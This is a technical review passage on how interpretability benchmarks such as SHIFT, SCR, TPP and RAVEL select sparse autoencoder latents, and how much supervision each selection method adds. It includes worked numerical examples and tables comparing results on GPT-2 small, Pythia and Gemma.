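SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, shortlists latents by attribution and leaves the final choice to a person. It is meant to stop a classifier from relying on something irrelevant. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender, profession or both.

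They then took these steps:

1. **Shortlist the latents.** They used attribution to find the latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, which gave 67.
2. **Inspect them.** For each latent, a person read the texts on which it fired most strongly and looked at which output tokens changed most when the latent was set to zero.
3. **Remove the irrelevant ones.** The person judged that 55 of the 67 had nothing to do with profession, and the researchers set these to zero.
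4. **Retrain, if needed.** They trained the classifier again on the same biased data to recover any accuracy lost in step 3.

They tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% after step 3 and to 93.1% after retraining. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0% after step 3, close to the 50% expected by chance.

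The person in step 2 never saw examples that separate gender from profession. To measure how much such examples would help, Marks and colleagues built a "feature skyline". They used the balanced set to find the 55 latents on the shortlist that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on gender, and removed those instead. This also gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, but on the worst of the four groups the skyline scored 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the human selection. The skyline is therefore not a strict upper limit, and extra labels do not guarantee a better selection.

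### Spurious Correlation Removal

Repeating the human inspection for hundreds of SAEs would be impractical. Karvonen and colleagues therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, which they call Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It starts from a probe trained on biased data and zeroes a set of latents related to the unwanted signal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

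SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three terms are accuracies on the wanted label in the balanced set. A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe before any change, A_abl is its accuracy after the latents are zeroed, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted label. The score is 0 if zeroing the latents leaves accuracy unchanged, 1 if it raises accuracy to the oracle's level, and negative if it lowers accuracy.

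For professors and nurses in Pythia-70M, the biased probe had an accuracy of 0.72 on profession, which rose to 0.91 with the best SAE. If the oracle's accuracy were 0.95, the score would be

SCR = (0.91 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.72) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

The probe's accuracy on gender fell from 0.77 to 0.52 at the same time. Some of this fall was unavoidable for profession accuracy to improve much, because the two accuracies can add up to at most 1.5 and already added up to 1.49 before the intervention. The limit is 1.5 because the profession and gender labels agree on half of the balanced set and conflict on the other half, where each prediction can match only one of them.

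The test works only if the probe learns some of both signals, gender and profession. The biased probes relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M but mostly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test and removed profession to improve accuracy on gender. The "spurious" signal in an SCR score is therefore the one the evaluator chose to remove.

### From a person's judgement to a gender label

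The 2024 paper selects latents for SCR in two ways. The first, which is close to SHIFT, ranks latents by the absolute value of their attribution to the biased probe. A language model then replaces the human judge and keeps only the latents it classifies as unrelated to the wanted concept. The second trains another probe to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and zeroes the latents with the largest absolute attributions to that probe. This method doesn't need a person or a language model to judge the latents.

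Karvonen and colleagues use only the second method in SAEBench. The 2024 paper states that this method corresponds to the feature skyline in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. The method began as a comparison with extra supervision and is now the standard way to select latents for the test.

The change matters because SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has data that separate the two signals, and a useful gender probe requires such data. In the biased set every man is a professor and every woman is a nurse, so a probe trained on gender would be the same as one trained on profession. To separate the two, the evaluator needs labeled examples of female professors or male nurses. A high SCR score in SAEBench therefore shows that someone with gender labels can find latents to remove, but not that someone without them could.

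The two skylines also differ slightly. Marks and colleagues chose only from the 67 latents that mattered to the biased classifier, while SAEBench ranks all the latents by their contribution to a separate gender probe. If the biased classifier relied on only some aspects of gender, such as pronouns, SAEBench's ranking may also select latents that the classifier barely uses.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for selecting latents by probe attribution without a language-model judge. Human evaluation and an automated judge both indicated that the selected latents were interpretable and matched the intended concepts, and using a judge would add cost and possible biases. The 2024 paper adds that the gender-probe method is a good proxy for the original one and takes only seconds once the activations have been computed, which makes it practical to test an SAE repeatedly during training.

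These reasons are persuasive if the aim is to compare SAEs, because the evaluator wants to know whether an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, and a poor human or automated judge would make that harder to tell. The reasons are less persuasive for someone who wants to use SHIFT on a real classifier and lacks the labels.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as SCR, works with any set of text classes, whereas SCR requires two labels that can be made to coincide. The evaluator trains one probe per class and selects the latents with the highest attributions to each probe, then zeroes the latents selected for one class at a time and measures the accuracy of every probe.

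TPP selects latents as SCR does, except that it keeps the sign of the attributions, because it needs only latents that push a probe towards its class. SCR uses absolute attributions because latents for "male" and latents for "female" both carry gender.

Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j before any change, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the latents for class i are zeroed. SAEBench prints the score as

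TPP = mean over i = j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ)

Here is an invented example with three professions:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accountant | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Architect | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Attorney | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Removing a probe's own latents changes its accuracy by −0.30, −0.25 and −0.20 for the three probes, an average of −0.25. The six changes for the other classes average −0.02. The printed formula gives −0.25 − (−0.02) = −0.23.

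The SAE has isolated the classes well, yet its score is negative, even though SAEBench describes high scores as good. The reported scores probably count drops in accuracy as positive, which would give 0.25 − 0.02 = +0.23. Anyone who implements the formula should reverse the sign before comparing results.

The 2024 paper prints the formula with a maximum in place of each mean. Read literally, the maximum picks the smallest drop in each group, and the score is −0.20 − (−0.01) = −0.19. If the maximum applies to the size of the drops, the score is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The same table can therefore give four different scores, so anyone reporting a TPP score should state the exact formula.

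Both tests also depend on how many latents the evaluator zeroes. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues increased the number until the scores of different SAEs were statistically distinguishable, and found that larger models needed more. They describe the best number as an open problem. SAEBench tests six values between 5 and 500 and uses 20 for its main results, because a person could still inspect that many latents. The ranking of SAE designs was consistent from 5 to 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

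### Selecting and scoring with related probes

Both tests use probes to choose the latents and probes to score them, which raises the question of whether the result is circular.

In SCR, the biased probe has learned some of what the gender probe detects, so removing the latents that matter most to the gender probe will almost certainly weaken the gender signal in the biased probe too. But the score measures accuracy on profession, which the gender probe was never trained to predict. Suppose a latent fires on female nurses and carries information about both gender and profession. It will rank highly for gender, and removing it will also damage the biased probe's ability to recognise nurses. An SAE full of such latents should get a low score, so SCR can still expose a failure to separate the two concepts.

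TPP is more circular because it uses the same probe to rank the latents for a class and to measure the effect of removing them. A large drop in accuracy for that class therefore partly results from how the latents were chosen. Most of the independent evidence comes from the other probes, which are not used to choose the latents and whose accuracy should stay the same.

Some results suggest that SAEs can score well for the wrong reasons even when latents are selected by attribution. The 2024 paper reports that an SAE with random, untrained weights did relatively well on TPP when no language model filtered the latents. About 9,000 of its latents were active at a time, more than the 2,304 dimensions of the model's activations, and Karvonen and colleagues believe that this density explains the score. In SAEBench, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher on TPP than SAEs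 trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing the two, because probes on the random model start at lower accuracy. On SCR, the SAEs trained on the real model did much better.

Neither SCR nor TPP requires the language model to produce an answer. Both apply linear probes directly to the edited activations, which is why SCR takes about 6 minutes per SAE and TPP about 2, far less than RAVEL. A good score shows that the SAE separates concepts in a form that a linear probe can detect. A researcher who wants latents that change the model's answer from "France" to "Japan" has to compute attributions to the model's own answer, or train the selection on the interventions the benchmark scores.

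## Selecting latents by learning a mask

A learned *mask* has one trainable number per latent, which determines whether that latent is swapped. Chaudhary and Geiger call this method differential binary masking (DBM).

Trying every set of latents is impossible, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has 2^16,384 possible sets. A yes-or-no choice about whether to swap each latent also has no gradient to train on. The mask therefore starts soft, with every latent partly swapped, and training moves it toward either swapping each latent fully or leaving it alone.

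### Training a mask step by step

Write mⱼ for the number attached to latent j (it is unrelated to the output measure m in the previous section). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature T controls how sharply it does so. To train a mask for the country, the researcher repeats these steps:

1. **Encode.** Run the language model on a base input about Paris and a source input about Tokyo, and pass both vectors through the SAE's encoder.
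2. **Mix.** Give each latent a value between its base and source activations: h′ⱼ = (1 − σ(mⱼ/T)) · hⱼ(base) + σ(mⱼ/T) · hⱼ(source).
3. **Decode and run.** Turn the mixed list back into a vector, put it into the model and let the model finish the base prompt.
4. **Compare.** Compute the cross-entropy, −log p(correct answer). The correct answer is "Japan" if the prompt asks for the country and "French" if it asks for the language.
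5. **Update.** Change each mⱼ slightly in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy. The weights of the model and the SAE stay fixed.
6. **Cool.** Lower T and continue with the next batch of pairs.

The table shows the effect of cooling on latents A and C from the Paris example. A pushes the model towards "France" and has m = 0.5, while C pushes it towards "French" and has m = −0.2. Both are inactive on Tokyo, so a full swap would set them to 0. In real training the two values of m would also change, but here they stay fixed to isolate the effect of T.

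| T | σ(0.5/T) | σ(−0.2/T) | A after mixing (5 at Paris) | C after mixing (3 at Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 3 |

At T = 10, the mask affects the two latents almost equally. At T = 0.1, it swaps A almost completely, but C still loses 12% of its activation. Only the lowest temperature gives a clear set, which includes A and excludes C.

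The derivative of the loss L shows what moves each number:

∂L/∂mⱼ = (∂L/∂h′ⱼ) × (hⱼ(source) − hⱼ(base)) × σ(mⱼ/T)(1 − σ(mⱼ/T))/T

The product of the first two factors is the attribution-patching score, with the loss as the output. Training a mask is therefore similar to computing attributions repeatedly, each time with the other latents partly swapped. This helps when two latents duplicate each other. If A and another latent both push the model towards "France", swapping either one alone may leave the answer unchanged. The loss stays high until training has swapped both, whereas an L1-penalised probe might drop one as redundant.

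Latent E has no effect on any answer, so the first factor of its derivative is zero and its mask parameter never changes. Whether E ends up in the set therefore depends on its starting value. Chaudhary and Geiger train on cross-entropy alone, with no penalty for swapping more latents. Adding a penalty such as λ Σ σ(mⱼ/T) to the loss would remove E from the set, along with latents whose effect is too small to outweigh the penalty.

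Cross-entropy also never quite reaches zero, so a latent that raises the probability of "Japan" from 0.95 to 0.97 lowers the loss even though the answer was already right. Without a penalty, training therefore tends to add latents with small effects, as long as they do little harm to the other attribute.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger used masks to test whether public SAEs for GPT-2 small separate a city's country from its continent. The model is weak, so they put five solved examples before each question. After filtering, their 40 cities gave 1,600 interventions that target the country and 1,600 that target the continent. They used 70% of these 3,200 interventions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They split the interventions at random to give the SAEs the best chance of success, but the same cities can appear in training and testing,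 so the scores don't measure whether a mask works on new cities.

They tested four SAEs:

- The OpenAI SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each token, a design known as TopK.
- The Bloom SAE has the standard design described at the start of the report.
- The Apollo e2e SAE was trained "end to end", with an extra term that keeps the model's output on the reconstruction close to its normal output.
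- The Apollo e2e+ds SAE adds a further term that keeps the activations in later layers close to normal.

For each SAE, they trained one mask for the country and one for the continent. They did the same for neurons, and for DAS they trained the directions and the mask together. The temperature fell from 10 to 0.1 over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). These are the Disentangle scores in percent:

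| Units | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo e2e | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

DAS scored about 95, so GPT-2 small stores the two facts in separable directions at these layers. Neurons scored about 72. The OpenAI SAE scored about the same as neurons, and the other three SAEs scored lower. Every set of units had a mask trained on the same kind of data, so a poor choice of labels or descriptions cannot explain the gap between the SAEs and DAS. Poor reconstruction explains some of the gap, especially for the Bloom SAE at layer 1.

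The results for Apollo e2e+ds at layer 1 are hard to interpret. When Chaudhary and Geiger ran the model on this SAE's reconstructions without swapping anything, it got 1% of the country questions right. After swaps with the country mask, it got 86% right. Either the two measurements differed in a way the paper does not explain, or training the mask produced swaps that repaired the damage from reconstruction. In the second case, the mask would do more than select latents for a concept.

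### What the country mask contains

Chaudhary and Geiger also report how many latents each mask swaps. At layer 1, the country mask for the OpenAI SAE swapped 1.5% of all the SAE's latents, and another 0.6% were active but not swapped. The mask therefore swapped about 70% of the active latents.

"Country latents" is therefore a misleading name for the set, because the mask replaced most of what the SAE encodes about the city, not just a few latents that stand for countries. After the swap, the model gave the source city's country 95% of the time but kept the base city's continent only 51%. Many of the swapped latents may be unrelated to countries, because the loss did not penalize including them.

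The other masks show a similar pattern. This table gives the share of active units that each mask swapped at layer 1, calculated from the published fractions:

| Units | Country mask | Continent mask |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 89% | 12% |
| DAS | 76% | 21% |
| OpenAI SAE | 71% | 32% |
| Bloom SAE | 64% | 36% |
| Apollo e2e | 70% | 32% |
| Apollo e2e+ds | 67% | 33% |

In every row the two shares add up to about 100%. There is a simple reason to expect this when a test has only two attributes. Suppose Paris is the base and Tokyo the source. A country mask builds a vector with Tokyo's values inside the set and Paris's values outside it, and the model should answer "Japan" and "Europe". Now make Tokyo the base and Paris the source, and train a mask for the continent. The right answers are again "Japan" and "Europe", and swapping every latent *outside* the country set builds the same vector as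 before. A good continent mask is therefore roughly the complement of a good country mask. (The match is not exact, because later tokens can still read the base city from earlier layers.)

The "country latents" in this experiment could equally be described as all the latents except the continent ones. If the test also covered language and timezone, the country mask would have to leave those unchanged too, and fewer latents would be safe to swap.

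A mask's size alone doesn't show whether it works. DAS swapped 76% of its directions and still separated the two facts almost perfectly. The country mask for neurons is more worrying because it swapped 89% of them and preserved the continent only 46% of the time, though it changed the country 96% of the time.

Some of that 46% may come from pairs of cities on the same continent, where the continent answer stays right no matter how much of the vector is swapped. If 42% of the pairs shared a continent, replacing the whole vector would score (100 + 42)/2 = 71, the same as the neuron mask. Chaudhary and Geiger do not report this percentage, so it is unclear how much the neurons, or the OpenAI SAE at 73, improve on replacing the whole vector.

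### The multitask mask in SAEBench

In their version of RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the linear probe of Huang and colleagues with a mask. They call it a *multitask* mask because they train it on both goals of the benchmark at once. Half of the training examples are about the target attribute, and the loss rewards a change in the model's answer. The other half are about other attributes, and the loss rewards no change. The Disentangle score also weights Cause and Isolation equally, so the training loss closely follows the final score.

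For each entity type, they keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. The main settings differ from those of Chaudhary and Geiger in several ways:

| Setting | Chaudhary and Geiger | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 40 cities | 500 per type |
| Interventions | 3,200, split 70/10/20 | 7,000 for training, 3,000 for testing |
| Epochs | 20 | 2 |
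| Temperature | 10 to 0.1 | 1 to 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Karvonen and colleagues got their skyline of 0.87 by training directions and a mask together. They trained this combination for ten epochs instead of two because it has more parameters, and judged by eye when it had converged. The gap between an SAE and the skyline may therefore reflect longer training as well as better directions. Training a few SAE masks for ten epochs would show how much of the gap comes from the extra training.

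Two epochs may be too short for latents that rarely fire. Suppose a latent fires on only one of the 500 entities, and the evaluation draws its pairs evenly. The latent is then active in the base or the source in about 0.4% of the examples, or 56 of the 14,000 used over two epochs. In the rest, both activations are zero, so the latent's mask value receives no gradient. A neuron is nonzero on almost every input, so its mask value receives a gradient nearly every time. The same training schedule can therefore leave an SAE mask less well trained than a neuron mask.

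This may also affect comparisons between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token do better on RAVEL, since the usual range is 20 to 200. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to represent several concepts with each latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. But an SAE with more active latents also provides more latents to select from and more gradients for learning the mask. The RAVEL scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

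### Choosing latents for each edit

A mask selects one set of latents and uses it for every pair of inputs. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead choose new latents for each edit, to avoid penalising an SAE that represents the same fact with different latents in different contexts.

A mask can handle some of this variety because its set can include one latent for France, another for Japan and so on. It works less well when the same latent represents the country in one context and the language in another. Choosing latents separately for each edit lets the researcher swap such a latent only where it helps.

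Makelov and colleagues test GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that is the right answer (IO), the name that occurs twice (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). The SAEs reconstruct the activations of attention heads that earlier research had linked to the task.

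**The supervised dictionary.** For comparison, Makelov and colleagues compute one direction for each value of each attribute from labelled prompts. The direction for "IO is Mary" is

u(IO = Mary) = (average activation on prompts where IO is Mary) − (average activation on all prompts)

To change Mary to Anna, they subtract the direction for Mary and add the one for Anna. They then compare the model's next token with the one it gives when they insert the activation from a real prompt about Anna. *Edit accuracy* is the share of edits on which the two tokens agree. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that the supervised edits always had an edit accuracy above 80%, except for edits to S. For S, leaving the activation unedited often gave almost the same accuracy, so the test is not very informative about that attribute.

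**The SAE edit.** Let a_b be the activation on the base prompt and a_c the activation on the counterfactual prompt, which differs only in the attribute to be changed. The researcher removes a set R of latents that are active on the base prompt and adds a set A that are active on the counterfactual one. She looks for the sets that minimise

‖a_b − Σ hⱼ(base) dⱼ (over R) + Σ hⱼ(counterfactual) dⱼ (over A) − a_c‖

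with at most k latents in R and A together. Finding the best sets is computationally hard, so Makelov and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. Here is an invented example with k = 2, in which the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1:

| Latent | Mary prompt (base) | Anna prompt (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| IO is Mary | 4 | 0 |
| IO is Anna | 0 | 5 |
| S is John | 3 | 3 |
| IO comes first | 2 | 2 |

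If the reconstruction errors are equal, the squared distance between the activations is 4² + 5² = 41. Adding the Anna latent lowers it to 16, while removing the Mary latent lowers it only to 25. A greedy algorithm that makes the best single change at each step adds the Anna latent first and then removes the Mary latent, which brings the distance to 0.

A small k doesn't guarantee a precise edit. An SAE might have a single latent for the whole combination "IO is Mary, S is John, IO comes first". Exchanging it for the matching Anna latent also takes two changes, but it replaces the entire description of the prompt. Makelov and colleagues therefore measure how much of the reconstruction the edit removes. With b for the decoder's constant term, each latent has the weight

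weightⱼ = (hⱼdⱼ) · (x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²

and the weights add up to 1. In the example, the Mary latent has a weight of 16/(16 + 9 + 4) = 0.55. The single latent for the whole combination would have a weight of 1. A successful edit should have high accuracy and remove little weight.

With k = 2, standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which use a separate step to decide whether a latent fires, and TopK SAEs were competitive with it. Makelov and colleagues also tried choosing latents by how well their firing matched the attribute values, measured by F1 score, but the newer SAEs did best when the optimiser could choose freely among all active latents.

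The 2024 version was more negative, concluding that SAEs fell short of supervised dictionaries. Between the two versions, Makelov and colleagues added the newer SAE designs and improved how they picked SAEs for the test. A poor result in this test therefore does not necessarily apply to SAEs in general.

As a control, they trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, so the optimiser cannot get good edits from any set of directions it is given. However, the 2024 version found that SAEs trained on general web text did only about as well as this control and often needed 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect.

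This matters for RAVEL because the public SAEs researchers test on it were trained on general text. The SAEs that were competitive on the indirect object task had a large advantage because they were trained on prompts from that task.

Two smaller experiments had different results. In one, the model reads a sentence about an event that began in, for example, 1711 and has to complete the year it ended. Exchanging two latents in an SAE, again trained on the task, gave the same prediction as the real counterfactual activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention. The other experiment tested whether latents from TopK SAEs trained on a collection of children's stories could be used to change which animal or sport a character liked. Changing up to eight latents did not recover the full effect of the supervised directions.

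The method does not transfer directly to RAVEL. In the indirect-object task, the researcher can write a prompt in which only one name changes and use its activation as the target. In RAVEL, she would need the activation for a city that is in Japan but otherwise like Paris, and no such city exists. She could instead look for latents that produce the right answers, but she would need the answers for the prompts she is scoring. A good result would show that a few latents can make each edit, but not that any fixed set of latents represents the country.

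### Signs that a mask has failed

**The mask selects almost everything.** If a mask swaps most of the active latents and Isolation is also low, it may be doing little more than replacing the whole vector. The researcher can add a penalty on the number of swapped latents and retrain the mask. If the score holds as the set shrinks, the extra latents were unnecessary. If the score falls as soon as the set shrinks, the information may be spread over many latents, or the penalty may be too strong.

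**Some mask entries stay between 0 and 1.** A latent with σ(mⱼ/T) = 0.5 takes a value halfway between base and source, which may not occur on any real input. The score then reflects blended activations rather than the effect of swapping a specific set of latents. To detect this, the researcher can round every mask entry to 0 or 1 and measure the score again. A large change means the original score depended on partial swaps.

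For an entry to end below 0.05 or above 0.95, mⱼ must be at least 2.94 × T away from zero. This distance is 0.29 at Chaudhary and Geiger's final temperature, but only 0.0003 at Karvonen and colleagues'. With a learning rate of 0.001, an optimiser such as Adam moves each mⱼ by roughly 0.001 per update, so one update could put a latent firmly in or out of the SAEBench mask. A mask can therefore look hard even when training provided almost no evidence about many of its latents, so the values of mⱼ are worth checking as well as the final mask.

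**The selection depends on the learning rate.** Both studies list a single learning rate, 0.001, so they don't show how sensitive their masks are to it. A rough calculation suggests it can matter a lot. If Chaudhary and Geiger trained each mask on 70% of its 1,600 interventions in batches of 16, 20 epochs gave 1,400 updates. With Adam, a mask parameter that starts at zero could move by about 1.4, which is plenty to harden the mask at T = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it could move by only 0.14, and no mask entry could exceed σ(1.4) = 0.80.

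A learning rate that is too high causes the opposite problem. If a few early batches push mⱼ to 5 while T is still 1, the entry is already at 0.993 and the last factor in its derivative has fallen to about 3% of its maximum. Later examples can then do little to reverse the choice. Training the mask at several learning rates, and with several random seeds for each, would reveal both problems. The researcher should compare the selected latents as well as the scores, because two masks can reach the same Disentangle score by selecting different latents.

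## How much supervision each procedure adds

A learned mask is trained on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, with the right answers supplied, while a researcher who selects latents by searching their written descriptions has none of those answers. Both methods can produce a Disentangle score for the same SAE, but the two scores measure different things.

### Two questions a score can answer

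The two questions are whether the dictionary contains a set of latents that represents the variable and whether someone without the answers could find that set.

Chaudhary and Geiger test whether suitable latents exist, and they made the test easier in several ways to give the SAEs their best chance. This help makes sense because a failure despite it is stronger evidence against the SAEs. SHIFT tests whether a person can find suitable latents, since the person who sorted them never saw a female professor or a male nurse.

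To test whether a dictionary contains a high-scoring set of latents, the researcher should search as hard as she can. Apart from sampling noise, the set the mask selects can't score higher on fresh data than the best set in the dictionary. A high score therefore shows that a high-scoring set exists, but a low score is weaker evidence that none does, because training may have missed a better set.

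If a colleague without the answers selects latents from the same SAE and scores U, U will usually be lower than S, because the mask was chosen with more information. A supervised selection can therefore be treated as an upper estimate of a dictionary's quality, since an SAE that scores badly when latents are selected using the answers will rarely do better when they are selected using only descriptions. The estimate is not a strict limit. In SHIFT, the human selection beat the label-informed one on the worst of the four groups.

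U also depends on how good the latents' descriptions are. Measuring both S and U lets a researcher separate the effect of the descriptions from the quality of the SAE, because the difference between S and U estimates how much is lost by not having the answers.

There are two objections to relying on S alone. First, a strong search may find a high-scoring set even in a poor dictionary, so researchers also test random dictionaries and shuffled labels. Second, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their tests depend on human hypotheses about what an SAE should learn, which may not match how the model represents things. An SAE could then score badly because the model doesn't use the variable being tested, though a high DAS score on the same variable makes this explanation unlikely.

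Being able to find a variable among the latents matters most when nobody already knows the right answers. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknowns, but a mask can't help with that because training it requires a named variable and the right answers. Even a perfect S would not show whether a researcher browsing the latents would have noticed the variable.

A separate drop in performance comes from learning the dictionary without labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) measures this drop on artificial data whose true latents are known. Under favourable conditions, SAEs trained only on the activations came close to a supervised ceiling, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to having to identify the latents from data alone. But the comparison uses linear regression, which does not depend on the order of the latents, so nobody had to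 select individual latents. The small gap therefore does not show that a researcher could find the latents for a given concept. The paper also notes that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different decompositions, so a score for one SAE may not hold for another.

### What each procedure consumes

The table lists the information each procedure uses to select its units. It includes DAS for comparison, although DAS builds its directions instead of selecting them.

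| Procedure | Class labels | Counterfactual pairs with target outputs | Gradients through the model | Human or LLM judgements | Layer and token known in advance | Settings chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (sparse probing) | 4,000 texts per question | No | No | No | Layer | No |
| L1-penalised probe (original RAVEL) | Attribute value of each entity | Development data only | No | No | Layer and token | Penalty, on development data |
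| Firing frequency (unlearning) | Two corpora | No | No | No | Layer | 16 settings, on the reported metric |
| Written descriptions | No | No | No | LLM | Layer | No |
| SHIFT | Wanted label, on biased data | No | Yes | Human | No, SAEs at many locations | No |
| Probe attribution (SCR, TPP) | Every concept tested | No | No | Optional LLM | Layer | Six set sizes, one used for main results |
| Attribution to the model's answer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Layer and token | Cut-off, if tuned |
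| Learned mask | No | 7,000 in SAEBench, about 30,000 in MIB | Yes | No | Layer and token | Best layer and token in MIB |
| DAS | No | About 30,000 in MIB | Yes | No | Layer and token | Best layer and token in MIB |

These kinds of information differ in how helpful they are. Class labels identify the concept but not how the model uses it. Gradients show which latents affect an output, and they require computing time but no annotation.

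Counterfactual pairs with target outputs are the most informative, because they specify what the model should output after a swap. They also build in the researcher's theory that country and language are separate variables. Mueller and colleagues train their masks to maximise the benchmark's own metric on the training data, so each RAVEL mask is trained on about 30,000 worked examples of the test. Held-out pairs show whether the selection works on new examples, but not whether someone without the worked examples would have found it.

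Selecting latents with an LLM judge requires some human labelling, because someone has to check the judge's ratings, but much less than a probe needs. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the judge's prompt where its ratings differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge still tended to miss related latents, so they counted any rating above 0 out of 4 as related.

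Knowledge of where to intervene can come from years of earlier research. For the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues intervene on four attention heads in GPT-2 small that a previous study had identified. The target outputs also come from experiments on those heads, in which they swapped in activations that changed the subject's name, its position or both. They fitted a linear formula to the resulting changes in the model's preference between the two names, and this formula supplies the targets for the mask and for DAS.

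For their other tasks, they keep the best-scoring token at each layer before averaging over the layers, so even the average depends on selecting tokens by score. Every method gets the same search, which keeps the comparison fair. But the scores are likely to be higher than a researcher would get if they had to choose one layer and token in advance.

A learned mask is the best choice for the existence question. Attribution to the model's answer also suits it and takes less computing time, but it is a weaker search because it scores each latent separately. SCR also belongs under the existence question because its gender probe needs labels that a SHIFT user lacks.

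Written descriptions and SHIFT suit the findability question if the researcher chooses all settings without looking at the reported score. Rules based on labelled examples fall in between, because they test whether the latents could be found by someone who can recognise the concept in text but doesn't know how the model should respond to a swap.

### A bound on the information in a selection

How much of a score could come from the selection instead of the SAE? A rough answer comes from counting the possible selections. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k units from N, so specifying one of them takes

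log₂ C(N, k) bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The figures in this table are original arithmetic and come from none of the papers. They use an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vector has 2,304 neurons, and assume that only 200 latents ever fire on the task.

| Units to choose from | Exactly 20 units | Any number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 latents | 259 bits | 65,536 bits |
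| 2,304 neurons | 162 bits | 2,304 bits |
| 200 latents that ever fire on the task | 90 bits | 200 bits |

The last row is the better measure of how much freedom the selection has, and it is lower for the SAE than for neurons. The first row is far higher for the SAE, but it includes latents that are zero on every base and source input. Swapping those latents changes nothing, so most of the sets counted in the first row behave like other sets in that row. The result depends on how many latents fire, which the researcher can count from the task prompts without knowing any answers.

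The bound is most useful when it is small compared with the information in the labels. Picking one latent from 65,536 takes 16 bits, while the labels on 144 texts, half of them positive, can hold about 140 bits. Selection alone therefore can't produce a close match to arbitrary labels on that many texts, so a close match must come mostly from the latent itself.

For larger selections, a standard result from learning theory converts bits into a possible error. If the researcher chooses among 2^B sets using n independent pairs, then with 95% probability the training accuracy of the chosen set exceeds its true accuracy by at most

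√((B ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

With SAEBench's 7,000 training pairs, this limit is 0.11 for 259 bits, 0.09 for 162 bits and 0.07 for 90 bits. It is 0.34 for a mask that may include any number of neurons, and above 1 for a mask over all 65,536 latents, so in that case it rules out nothing. The true limits are looser because SAEBench builds its pairs from only 500 entities per type, so the pairs are not independent.

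All these numbers are upper limits on how much a selection can fit. A mask with 65,536 free choices may have used only a few of them to match the training answers. Whatever the limit, a good score on new cities is direct evidence that the mask learned something general. A selection with a low limit can still pick the wrong concept. For example, it takes few bits to select latent C, which stands for French, when the target is France.

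The bit count also ignores which data the researcher used to make each choice. Searching 26 layers and two tokens in Gemma-2-2B adds only 5.7 bits, and choosing among the 16 settings of the unlearning test adds 4. But if she uses the reported score to make these choices, no held-out data remain to correct for luck, so these few bits can be a bigger problem than 259 bits chosen on training data.

### One number per unit or a new direction

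A mask can only switch existing units on or off. Suppose a model has just two neurons and stores the country along a direction 30 degrees from the first. A mask over the neurons can select the first, the second, both or neither, and none of these isolates the country. A mask over SAE latents can select a latent at 31 degrees if the SAE has one, but it can't create one. DAS can rotate its own direction until it reaches 30 degrees.

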